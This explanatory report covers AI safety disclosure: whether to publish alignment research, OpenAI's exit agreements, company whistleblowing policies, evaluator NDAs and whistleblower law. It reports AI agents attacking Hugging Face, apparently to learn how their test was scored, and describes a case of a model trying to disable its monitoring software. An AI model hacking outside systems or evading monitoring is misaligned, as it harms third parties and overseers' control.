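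Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security research. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues object that a company could use this right to punish researchers for an embarrassing finding. After seeing an early draft of their proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety.

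HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. But a company's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution or bind other companies. It also doesn't help the researcher in case A, who broke nobody's terms by finding the trick.

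### Whether to publish alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of it, like case A, has no natural deadline, and people in the field disagree about whether to publish it at all.

Some argue that nearly every insight into how AI works also helps people build more powerful AI, and that even a little help is harmful. They think alignment has to be solved before anyone builds AI far more capable than people, so an insight that helps alignment can still do harm if it helps capabilities more. On this view, the fact that an idea is minor or already public is a poor excuse for sharing it, because small effects add up and repeating an idea draws attention to it.

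They are right that a small harm is still a harm, but silence also slows alignment research. Suppose alignment and capabilities research each need another 60 months. If alignment researchers stopped publishing, their work might run at half speed and take 120 months, while capabilities research lost 10 percent of its speed and took 67. Alignment would then finish about 53 months after capabilities instead of at the same time. In this example, silence helps only if it slows capabilities research by a larger percentage than alignment research.

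Critics of secrecy estimate that more than ten times as many people work on AI capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up that work by less than 10 percent, and even 10 percent is probably too high an estimate. The usual reply is that a single finding can matter far more than the number of people involved. The standard example is training models on human ratings of their answers, a method with roots in safety research that helped turn text predictors into popular chatbots. How much this method sped up AI progress is disputed.

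It seems better to judge findings one at a time. AI researchers have far more ideas than they can test, so what they lack is knowledge of which ones work. A speculative essay on alignment gives capabilities researchers little, while a tested way to train models more cheaply gives them a lot. The researcher in case A has a result of the second kind, and even one strong critic of secrecy would want people to think carefully before publishing it.

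The opposing argument is that nobody can check or use safety work that stays secret. Checking matters a great deal in alignment. A capabilities researcher can see whether a model's scores improve, but there may be no good test of a theory about when models deceive people, so alignment researchers depend on critics to find mistakes. Still, ten capable critics in a private group might find most of those mistakes.

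Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to putting a finding to use. A safety method protects people only if the companies that train powerful models adopt it, and they are less likely to do so if they haven't heard of it. This is a strong reason to publish findings that help mainly with safety. It is weaker in case A, because the same companies that would need the safety benefit would also use the cheaper training to build more powerful models.

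### Case A in numbers

Let m be the number of months by which publication brings the trick forward, b the benefit of each extra month to safety research, and h the harm from each extra month of cheaper training. The net value of publishing is

m × (b − h)

Suppose the monthly benefit of publishing, b, is $2 million, the monthly harm, h, is $3 million, and everyone else would otherwise discover the trick in 12 months. Publishing then does $12 million of net harm. If they would discover it in three months, the net harm is only $3 million. When everyone would discover the trick at the same time, an earlier date shrinks the net effect of publishing but doesn't change whether it is good or bad.

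The answer can change if AI companies would find the trick sooner than safety researchers. Suppose the companies would cause all the harm, and would find the trick in three months and keep it secret, while outside safety researchers would still have to wait 12 months. Publishing now would give the researchers the trick 12 months earlier, a benefit of $24 million, and the companies three months earlier, a harm of $9 million. The net benefit would be $15 million, and publishing would remain worthwhile as long as the companies would otherwise find the trick in less than eight months.

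The researcher could also share the trick with a few safety researchers. Suppose they can produce 60 percent of the benefit, or $14.4 million over 12 months, and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping the secret. Assume that any leak would happen immediately and have the same effect as publishing. With five recipients, the chance of a leak is 23 percent, so sharing is worth about $8.4 million on average (0.77 × 14.4 − 0.23 × 12).

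| What she does | When others would get the trick | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes | Everyone in 12 months | −$12 million |
| Publishes | Everyone in 3 months | −$3 million |
| Publishes | AI companies in 3 months, safety researchers in 12 | +$15 million |
| Shares with 5 people | Everyone in 12 months | +$8.4 million |
| Shares with 30 people | Everyone in 12 months | −$6.3 million |

Sharing stops being worthwhile at 16 recipients. A larger group might produce more of the benefit, but with 30 people the net result is negative even if they produce all of it.

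These results depend heavily on h, the number people disagree about most. Someone who thinks cheaper training does only $1 million of harm a month would value publishing in the first row at $12 million instead of −$12 million.

If the researcher thinks the two figures for h are equally likely, publishing now is worth nothing on average. But if she waits, she can still publish later. Suppose she spends two months asking people she trusts and learns which figure is right. If h is $1 million, she publishes and gains $10 million over the remaining ten months; if it is $3 million, she stays silent and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $5 million on average, provided nobody she asks leaks the trick and their answers are informative about h.

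## What do AI companies ask staff and outside evaluators to sign?

Unlike the researcher in case A, people who work for an AI company normally promise confidentiality when they join. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff for a second set of promises. Outside evaluators sign agreements too, in return for access to models and records that the public can't see.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

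Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build AGI. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement and he refused, but he didn't confirm this in public until 11 May, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

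The agreement banned signatories from ever criticising OpenAI in public, doing anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms risked losing their vested equity. This was harsher than the usual loss of unvested shares, because vested equity is pay for work already done. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017.

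Kokotajlo said the equity he could lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

The ban on mentioning the agreement made the agreement harder to resist. Someone about to leave couldn't learn from former colleagues what they had signed, whether anyone had refused, or what happened to those who did. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites. If Kokotajlo was the first to refuse, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believes, more than 99 percent of the people who received the terms had signed them. Someone may have refused before him without the public hearing about it.

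### What each promise forbade

Despite his refusal, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. The table shows roughly what each document would stop a former employee from saying.

| Statement | Confidentiality agreement signed on joining | Exit agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished safety test went badly | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The company's published safety plan has a serious gap | Allowed | Forbidden |
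| I no longer trust the company's leaders | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The company asked me to sign an exit agreement | Probably allowed | Forbidden |

On 4 June Kokotajlo wrote that he had left "after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly". His statement reveals no secret, so the confidentiality agreement didn't forbid it. Someone who had signed the exit agreement could have lost their equity for writing the same thing.

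If the employee in case B had signed only an NDA, he could say that he distrusts his company's safety report, but he couldn't mention the missing test. His word alone would be weak evidence, but it would mean more if ten former colleagues said the same. A non-disparagement clause prevents people from making such statements.

### OpenAI's retreat and the complaint to the SEC

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit agreements in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known that the agreements contained a threat to do so. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the threat.

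OpenAI also told current and former staff in a memo that it had never cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release former employees from existing ones, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat could still have kept people quiet, since they couldn't know that the company wouldn't carry it out. AIWI counts five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. This tells us little about how many it released, because people may have no reason to announce that they are free to speak. The legal publication Lawfare made the more important objection that OpenAI's promises left the law unchanged, so any AI company could propose similar terms in future.

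In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. The agreements appeared to require staff to ask OpenAI's permission first, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, although OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. The agreements also had no exemption for reporting securities violations, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*, which summarises a newspaper report.

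OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected staff who made protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. But a policy that permits reports to regulators is of limited use if staff have also signed a contract that seems to forbid such reports, because few people would risk their equity on a guess about which document takes priority. Five senators wrote to Altman about the complaint. The SEC has not said publicly whether it took any action.

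### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and another former employee, Daniel Ziegler, helped organise the Right to Warn letter, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, which suggests they thought open criticism was risky even after the company's retreat.

The letter asked AI companies to:

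1. stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
2. set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. support a culture of open criticism;
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Companies have done the most to meet the first demand. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June, would not enforce the old ones, and did not object to people saying they had signed. Other companies have done less. Google DeepMind's staff were still campaigning in the autumn of 2026 to have the clause removed from existing contracts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has experts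 grade companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The second demand has been partly met. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024, before the letter came out. Large developers covered by California's SB 53 must now provide an anonymous internal channel, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. But an internal channel sends reports to the company's own staff, and the demand also covered reports to regulators and an independent body.

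Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has met the third demand. Companies could publish how many reports they receive, what happens to those reports, and how the people who made them fare afterwards. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, has asked for such figures. The Future of Life Institute gave every company it assessed a score of zero for tracking these measures.

OpenAI has largely refused the fourth demand. OpenAI (2026) says that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures, and it defends the ban on national security grounds. There is a reasonable case for some restriction, since an employee could describe almost any training method as relevant to risk, and some test records contain instructions that attackers could use. But the ban also means that the company first decides what counts as a trade secret. If the employee in case B wanted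 to publish only the figure of 6 in 200, he would have to guess whether OpenAI's lawyers would object.

Jacob Hilton, who also signed the letter, credited OpenAI for dropping the non-disparagement terms. But he said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. A company can remove that fear only by giving up some of its power to sue. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Anthropic, however, publicly supported SB 53, which protects some whistleblowers.

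### The whistleblowing policies of five companies

Most large AI companies now have some kind of whistleblowing policy, but outsiders can read only some of them. The table summarises five companies' rules as of mid-2026. It is based partly on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), Google's *Code of Conduct*, the helpline page of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The rest comes from the Future of Life Institute's index and from companies' answers to the institute's earlier survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

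| Company | Published? | Who is covered | Which concerns | Channels | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Employees, interns, contractors and others providing services; former staff where EU law requires it | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern about AI safety | Managers, HR, legal, compliance, anonymous line, government bodies | No retaliation for good-faith reports to the company or authorities |
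| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Breaches of the framework; other internal policies cover other matters | Several, including an anonymous line and government bodies | No retaliation; NDAs do not block safety reports |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code | Employees, temporary staff, vendors, contractors, interns | Breaches of law or company policy; also AI safety, by its own account | Managers, HR, compliance, anonymous helpline, government bodies; board committee for complaints about top executives | No retaliation for reporting or helping an investigation |
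| Meta | Only a general code and a harassment policy | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Breaches of law or the code; a protocol for AI risks was in development | Several, including an outside reporting line | No retaliation; no stated exception to NDAs |
| xAI | No | Not stated | Breaches of law | Managers, HR, legal, regulators; anonymous reports allowed | Covers good-faith reports, but lists no banned forms of retaliation |

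xAI's framework mentions "employee escalation" as one way the company might learn of a dangerous incident. It doesn't tell employees whom to contact or promise them any protection. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that reports under its new protocol would go to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, among others. That would get reports to people who understand them, but it could be awkward for someone whose complaint is about one of those two executives.

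OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, first published in October 2024, originally described AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies. The 2026 version also covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. This addresses one complaint behind the Right to Warn letter, whose signatories feared risks that were not yet illegal.

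The policy treats the two kinds of concern differently. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. Thirty to 45 days after some investigations, including those into retaliation, it may contact the person who made the report again to ask whether anyone has punished them for reporting.

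Reports about AI safety go to the Compliance team, which consults internal experts and can pass the reports on to senior leaders or a safety committee of the board. Under the policy, this review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. That makes sense when colleagues disagree about how much testing is enough, because there may be no wrongdoing to investigate. The review has no deadline, but Compliance will tell the person who made the report when it is over.

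If the employee in case B worked at OpenAI, he could report the missing test as a safety concern or, because it is a possible breach of SB 53, as misconduct. If he reported it as a safety concern, Compliance might conclude that the right executives had known about the result and decided to release the model anyway. But those executives may be the people who left it out of the report. If he reported it as misconduct, an investigator would gather documents and interview the people involved. He would probably do better to report it as misconduct, or to say explicitly that it is both.

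He could also go straight to a government agency. OpenAI's policy says that staff need not warn the company first, and mentions the California Attorney General's hotline. But the policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct that staff should report, so a colleague who found out that he had spoken to a newspaper would be expected to report him. The policy mentions protection for going public only in an appendix on the EU, and only in limited circumstances set by law, such as an imminent danger to the public.

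In the 2025 survey, OpenAI nevertheless chose the answer that it fully protects disclosures to outsiders when internal channels fail. The question gave regulators, journalists and civil-society groups as examples, but OpenAI's explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. Such survey answers are a poor substitute for reading the policy, but outsiders have little other evidence of most of what Google and Meta promise.

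Anthropic's policy, published in late 2025, covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. AIWI welcomed a commitment to check compliance through internal and external reviews, but found it unclear how the policy fits with Anthropic's internal rules on other kinds of wrongdoing. An employee who sees something dangerous that the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention might not know which rules apply. For outsiders, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a form for reporting security flaws, reward programmes, and an email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems.

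The Future of Life Institute scored the quality of these policies out of 10. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The gap between xAI and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the top three are too close for their order to mean much. For instance, OpenAI got zero for letting investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, although its hotline allows this, according to its policy. Full marks on that item would raise its average to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic. Google scored 9 out of 10 for stating that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports, even though its British staff work under a lifetime ban on criticism.

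Employees also may not be able to enforce these policies. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it says so and the employment contract doesn't cancel them. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so their employers can dismiss them without giving a reason. An employee whom OpenAI punished for an internal report might need to rely on a statute and use the company's promise mainly as evidence.

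AIWI adds that people who reported internally make up more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone can't show that, because if 95 percent of whistleblowers went to their employer first, they would make up most of the cases even if going to a regulator were riskier.

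### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators usually want to test a model before its release, preferably without the safeguards that ordinary users face, and to tell people what they find. A company can grant this access on condition that it controls what they disclose.

Under the terms OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute, anyone who tests the public version of a model can publish without asking. Results from testing before release fall under an NDA, and evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI says it uses this power to protect confidential information. It has the final say over the text when it includes an evaluator's findings in its own safety report, and some findings stay internal.

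The findings that evaluators can publish freely therefore tend to come from weaker access. Before release, OpenAI gives some evaluators a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and lets those who need it read the model's reasoning. An evaluator who waits for the public version to publish without approval may lose both kinds of access, and also loses the chance to find a problem before anyone is using the model.

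METR has published under these terms and reported that OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. This statement is useful evidence about one report, and it would help if every evaluator included one, but it provides no evidence about reports that were never published.

Suppose evaluators carry out 100 tests and find serious problems in 20. The company approves publication of all 80 clean results but only ten of the bad ones. Even if no report is edited, only 11 percent of the published reports describe a serious problem, compared with 20 percent of all the tests. A public list of every evaluation the company commissioned would at least let readers see that ten were missing.

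Money can also affect what evaluators say. OpenAI lists METR and the American and British government testing bodies as having no financial ties to it. The list doesn't include Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, which OpenAI also used as evaluators. OpenAI gives evaluators free use of its models for testing but doesn't count this as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and says that payment never depends on their conclusions, but a firm that hopes for another contract may still soften its wording.

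### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let METR investigate. METR staff and an employee of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who was working for METR, spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved, according to The Free Press Journal. METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test they were taking was scored.

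The arrangement allowed METR to publish these findings even though they were embarrassing for OpenAI. It also gave METR evidence about the agents' behaviour that nobody could have got by testing a public model. But METR had only six days to study the messages of 1,200 agents, and its conclusions rest on the material OpenAI chose to show it.

An access agreement also doesn't settle what employees may tell the evaluators. The company's permission for METR to read certain records may not allow an engineer to discuss a related project, and the engineer's NDA still applies. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, was METR's technical contact during the investigation. The Free Press Journal notes that the report of the dismissals did not link them to that work. Even so, employees who deal with evaluators would be wise to get written confirmation of what they may share.

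### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and assess how well its models are aligned. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Early in October, The Free Press Journal still described Anthropic's plan as a future step.

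By June, OpenAI was piloting a longer arrangement with METR to regularly assess the risks of AI that does AI research and of people losing control of it. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because of that pilot and partly because METR lacked the staff.

Evaluators who stay for months can notice things that a two-week test would miss, such as a safety check that the company quietly stops running. But they may also come to depend on the company's goodwill. If the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, an evaluator who publishes something harsh may lose access. A fixed term would help, and so would the right to tell the public when the company refuses a request for records. The right to publish matters most. Without it, embedded evaluators would be in much the same position as the employee in case B, because they would know more than the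 public about the danger but their contract would stop them from saying so.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

An agreement can also stop an evaluator from revealing who funds its work. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. It kept the problems private so that AI companies couldn't train models on the answers. Epoch AI didn't mention that OpenAI had funded the project and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

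Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems, up from around 2 percent for earlier models. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, explained on LessWrong that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

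Anyone reading the o3 result needed to know that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers, even though there is no public evidence that it broke its word. None of this was an information hazard, since knowing who funds a test helps nobody build a dangerous system. The secrecy served OpenAI's commercial interests. It also affected the mathematicians who wrote the problems, many of whom didn't know about OpenAI's role when they agreed to contribute and some of whom might have refused.

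## Which disclosures does the law protect?

The employee in case B signed a contract that forbids him to reveal the missing test. Some laws override such contracts, but only for certain reports to certain people. He might have strong protection if he emails California's Attorney General, and none if he sends the same email to a newspaper.

### How whistleblower laws work

A lawyer advising him would ask five questions about any whistleblower law:

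- Does it cover him? Some laws protect every worker, others only employees with particular duties.
- Does it cover what he wants to report? Nearly all cover breaches of the law. Fewer cover dangers that are legal.
- Does it cover the person he wants to tell? Managers and government agencies usually count, but journalists rarely do.
- How sure must he be? Most laws require a reasonable belief. He can turn out to be wrong and keep his protection, as long as someone with the same information could sensibly have thought the same.
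- What does he get if the company retaliates anyway? He might get his job back, lost pay, damages or legal fees, often years later.

He gets nothing unless he passes the first four tests. If his lawyer puts his chances at 80 percent on each, and the tests are independent, his chance of passing all four is 41 percent (0.8^4). A law with vague definitions can therefore deter people even if courts would eventually read it generously.

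Laws also differ in the protection they offer. One may void the contract term that silences an employee, another may protect him from a lawsuit, and another may forbid the company to punish him. If he is protected only from lawsuits, the company can still dismiss him.

### General American rules

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies, so the employee would have to combine several.

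The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives him immunity if he reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. He could therefore send the Attorney General the full test log without facing a trade secret claim. The immunity also covers court filings under seal. An employer that doesn't tell staff about the immunity can't recover from them legal fees or extra damages for wilful misappropriation.

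But the immunity doesn't stop the company from dismissing him. It covers claims under trade secret law but not breach of contract, although courts often refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported to the authorities. He may also have to prove that he meets the conditions. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts let an insurer's lawsuit continue against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because the court couldn't yet tell what he had handed over or how he meant to use it. Taking only the documents the report requires is safer.

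The SEC has a stronger rule, Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule even if its agreement never stopped anyone from reporting. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required staff to give up any reward for whistleblowing.

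The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. If the employee's report led the SEC to collect a $10 million penalty, he would get between $1 million and $3 million, which might replace the $2 million in equity he could lose. People who expose fraud against the government can also receive money under the False Claims Act, as The Legal 500 notes, so he might have a claim if the company used the safety report to sell the model to a federal agency.

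Securities law helps him only if the missing test could have misled investors. That is plausible if the company used its safety record to raise money, but hard to argue if investors never saw the report and wouldn't have cared. The main protection against retaliation also requires him to have reported to the SEC before the company punished him. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that telling a manager isn't enough.

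California's general labour law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is broader. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a state or federal law has been broken and who tells a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. An amendment listed in LegiScan's *CA SB497* (2023) makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employer dismisses or demotes someone within 90 days of a report, the court presumes that the report was the reason unless the employer shows otherwise.

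The section doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching trade secret confidentiality, so the company could claim that it dismissed the employee for handing over the log, not for complaining about the safety report. He would reduce this risk by giving the Attorney General the date of the test and the figure of 6 in 200, and letting her office demand the log.

### Dangers that break no law

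Suppose the company's safety report had not mentioned monitoring software. It would contain no false statement about the software, and the employee might have no breach of the law to report, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

Sayidali and colleagues give a similar example, based on the attack on Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government body, the law might not have protected them. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. Laws for private companies mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud, and most state laws cover only reports of breaches of the law.

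An employee fired for such a warning could still sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that judges developed without a statute. But as the Harvard law student Ben Gantt observes, people are more likely to speak up if they know in advance that the company can't fire them for it.

New York is the main exception among the states. Its labour law covers private employees, former employees and many independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity, legal or not, poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can tell a manager or a public body. Before going to a public body, they must normally make a good-faith effort to alert the employer, unless, for example, the danger is imminent or they expect the employer to destroy evidence. New York's Attorney General, whose office counts as a public body, called for reports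 in September 2026. Connecticut passed its own law that year.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, extends protection in California to employees who report some dangers even when no law has been broken. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it protects any employee with a contract under California law who reports a breach of SB 53, but only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of law. Covered employees are those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

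Gantt reads the law more narrowly and applies the job test to both kinds of report. The Institute's reading seems better, since section 1102.5 already protects any employee who reports a breach of a state statute, including SB 53. But an employee who relies on section 1102.5 is also subject to its trade secret exception.

It isn't obvious who counts as a covered employee. The law defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

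- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour.

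An engineer who runs tests for such behaviour probably qualifies, but a salesperson who comes across the file probably doesn't. There are arguments both ways for a lawyer who edits safety reports. The six attempts in case B may not count as an incident, because they happened in a test, but the employee can still qualify if his job is to assess the risk of an incident.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that seriously injured one person in each of 500 incidents would not meet this threshold. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human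 oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. According to FindLaw's copy of the text, the law excludes some risks, including those from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

Gantt gives the example of an employee who discovers that a chatbot makes some users emotionally dependent and contributes to psychotic episodes. This is a danger to public health, but it probably isn't a catastrophic risk.

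In case B, a model that tries to switch off its monitoring software may be trying to evade control. The employee would still need to explain how this could hurt more than 50 people at once, which is easier if customers use the model to run a power grid than if they use it to write marketing emails. He would probably have a better case if he alleged that the published safety report was misleading, because he wouldn't have to predict a disaster. He doesn't know whether the company left the test out in good faith, but he needs only reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law.

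*California § 1107.1* (2025), part of the state's Labor Code, bars a frontier developer from using a rule, policy or contract to prevent covered employees from making these reports. The ban covers non-disparagement clauses as well as NDAs. But it applies only to reports made to the recipients the law lists, so an employee's contract would still forbid him to tell a journalist.

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a covered employee who uses the anonymous internal channel at a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Good faith is easier to show than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee each month on any investigation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's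 guide for employers, adds that the company must give its officers and directors quarterly summaries, except those accused in the report.

The monthly updates make it harder for a company to ignore a report and for its directors to claim later that nobody told them. But the person who made the report may not stay anonymous if only a few people have opened the file.

Lawyers disagree about what an employee can win under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig lists damages, court orders and legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages, leaves the remedies unclear and lacks a proper time limit for suing, which will make cases longer and more expensive. Until a court rules, a cautious employee would assume that he might get his job back and his legal fees but little more. Only the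 Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

The law might have covered many more people, since early drafts included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Late changes also cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, dropped outside audits and limited the duty to report stolen code to cases involving physical harm. The bill's sponsor later said he couldn't recall key details of the changes.

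SB 53 still provides some real protection. Before it passed, an engineer in California who warned the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger that broke no law had no statute written for that situation. But the people dropped from the bill include contractors and outside auditors, who often do the testing that reveals such dangers.

### The EU and Britain

The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects many more people than SB 53. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, volunteers, shareholders and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also covers a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act.

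The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the company in case B had given the European Commission's AI Office a safety file without the missing test, an employee in Paris could report the omission as a possible breach, provided he had reasonable grounds to believe that his information was true. The directive also covers conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules. It does not cover a danger unconnected to any EU rule, though national law may.

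A whistleblower can report internally or go straight to an authority. Since November 2025, the AI Office has run its own secure channel, which accepts anonymous reports. An authority must normally respond within three months, or six in justified cases. If nobody takes appropriate action in that time, the whistleblower can go public and keep his protection. He can also go public at once if he reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that authorities would fail to deal with it because, for instance, they are colluding with the company.

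The directive overrides NDAs if he reasonably thought he had to disclose the information to reveal the breach, and it treats such a disclosure of a trade secret as lawful. If he then suffers at work, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. But the directive won't excuse him if he committed a separate crime to get the file, such as hacking a colleague's account. It probably also does little for someone who works for an American company in San Francisco, even if he reports to the AI Office, because American employment law would govern his dismissal.

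Britain is no longer bound by EU rules, but its own law also protects disclosures about dangers that break no law. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, the worker must reasonably believe that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". A danger to one person is enough, whereas SB 53 requires a danger to more than 50. But tribunals have read "likely" to mean more probable than not, which is hard to show for a rare disaster. Someone who thinks a model has a 2 percent chance of killing thousands of people may do better to report a breach of a legal duty, if they can identify one.

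A worker can qualify for protection most easily by telling the employer. Reports to a regulator get similar protection if the regulator is on an official list for that subject and the worker reasonably believes that the information is substantially true. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so the worker would have to find one whose remit covers the concern, such as the regulator for data protection or workplace safety. To go to a newspaper or a safety group, the worker must also show that he wasn't acting for personal gain and that it was reasonable to go there. He must normally have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The conditions are looser if the failure is exceptionally serious.

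A British worker whose employer dismisses him for a protected disclosure can recover compensation with no upper limit. If he applies within seven days of his dismissal and his case looks strong, a tribunal can order that his pay continue until the hearing. The law covers agency staff and some contractors, but generally not people who are truly self-employed.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

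Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Congress with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons, cited AI companies' restrictive severance agreements and NDAs as a reason for the bill, according to his office's *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at any business, whatever its size. They could report three things:

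1. a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI;
2. a breach of federal law connected with AI;
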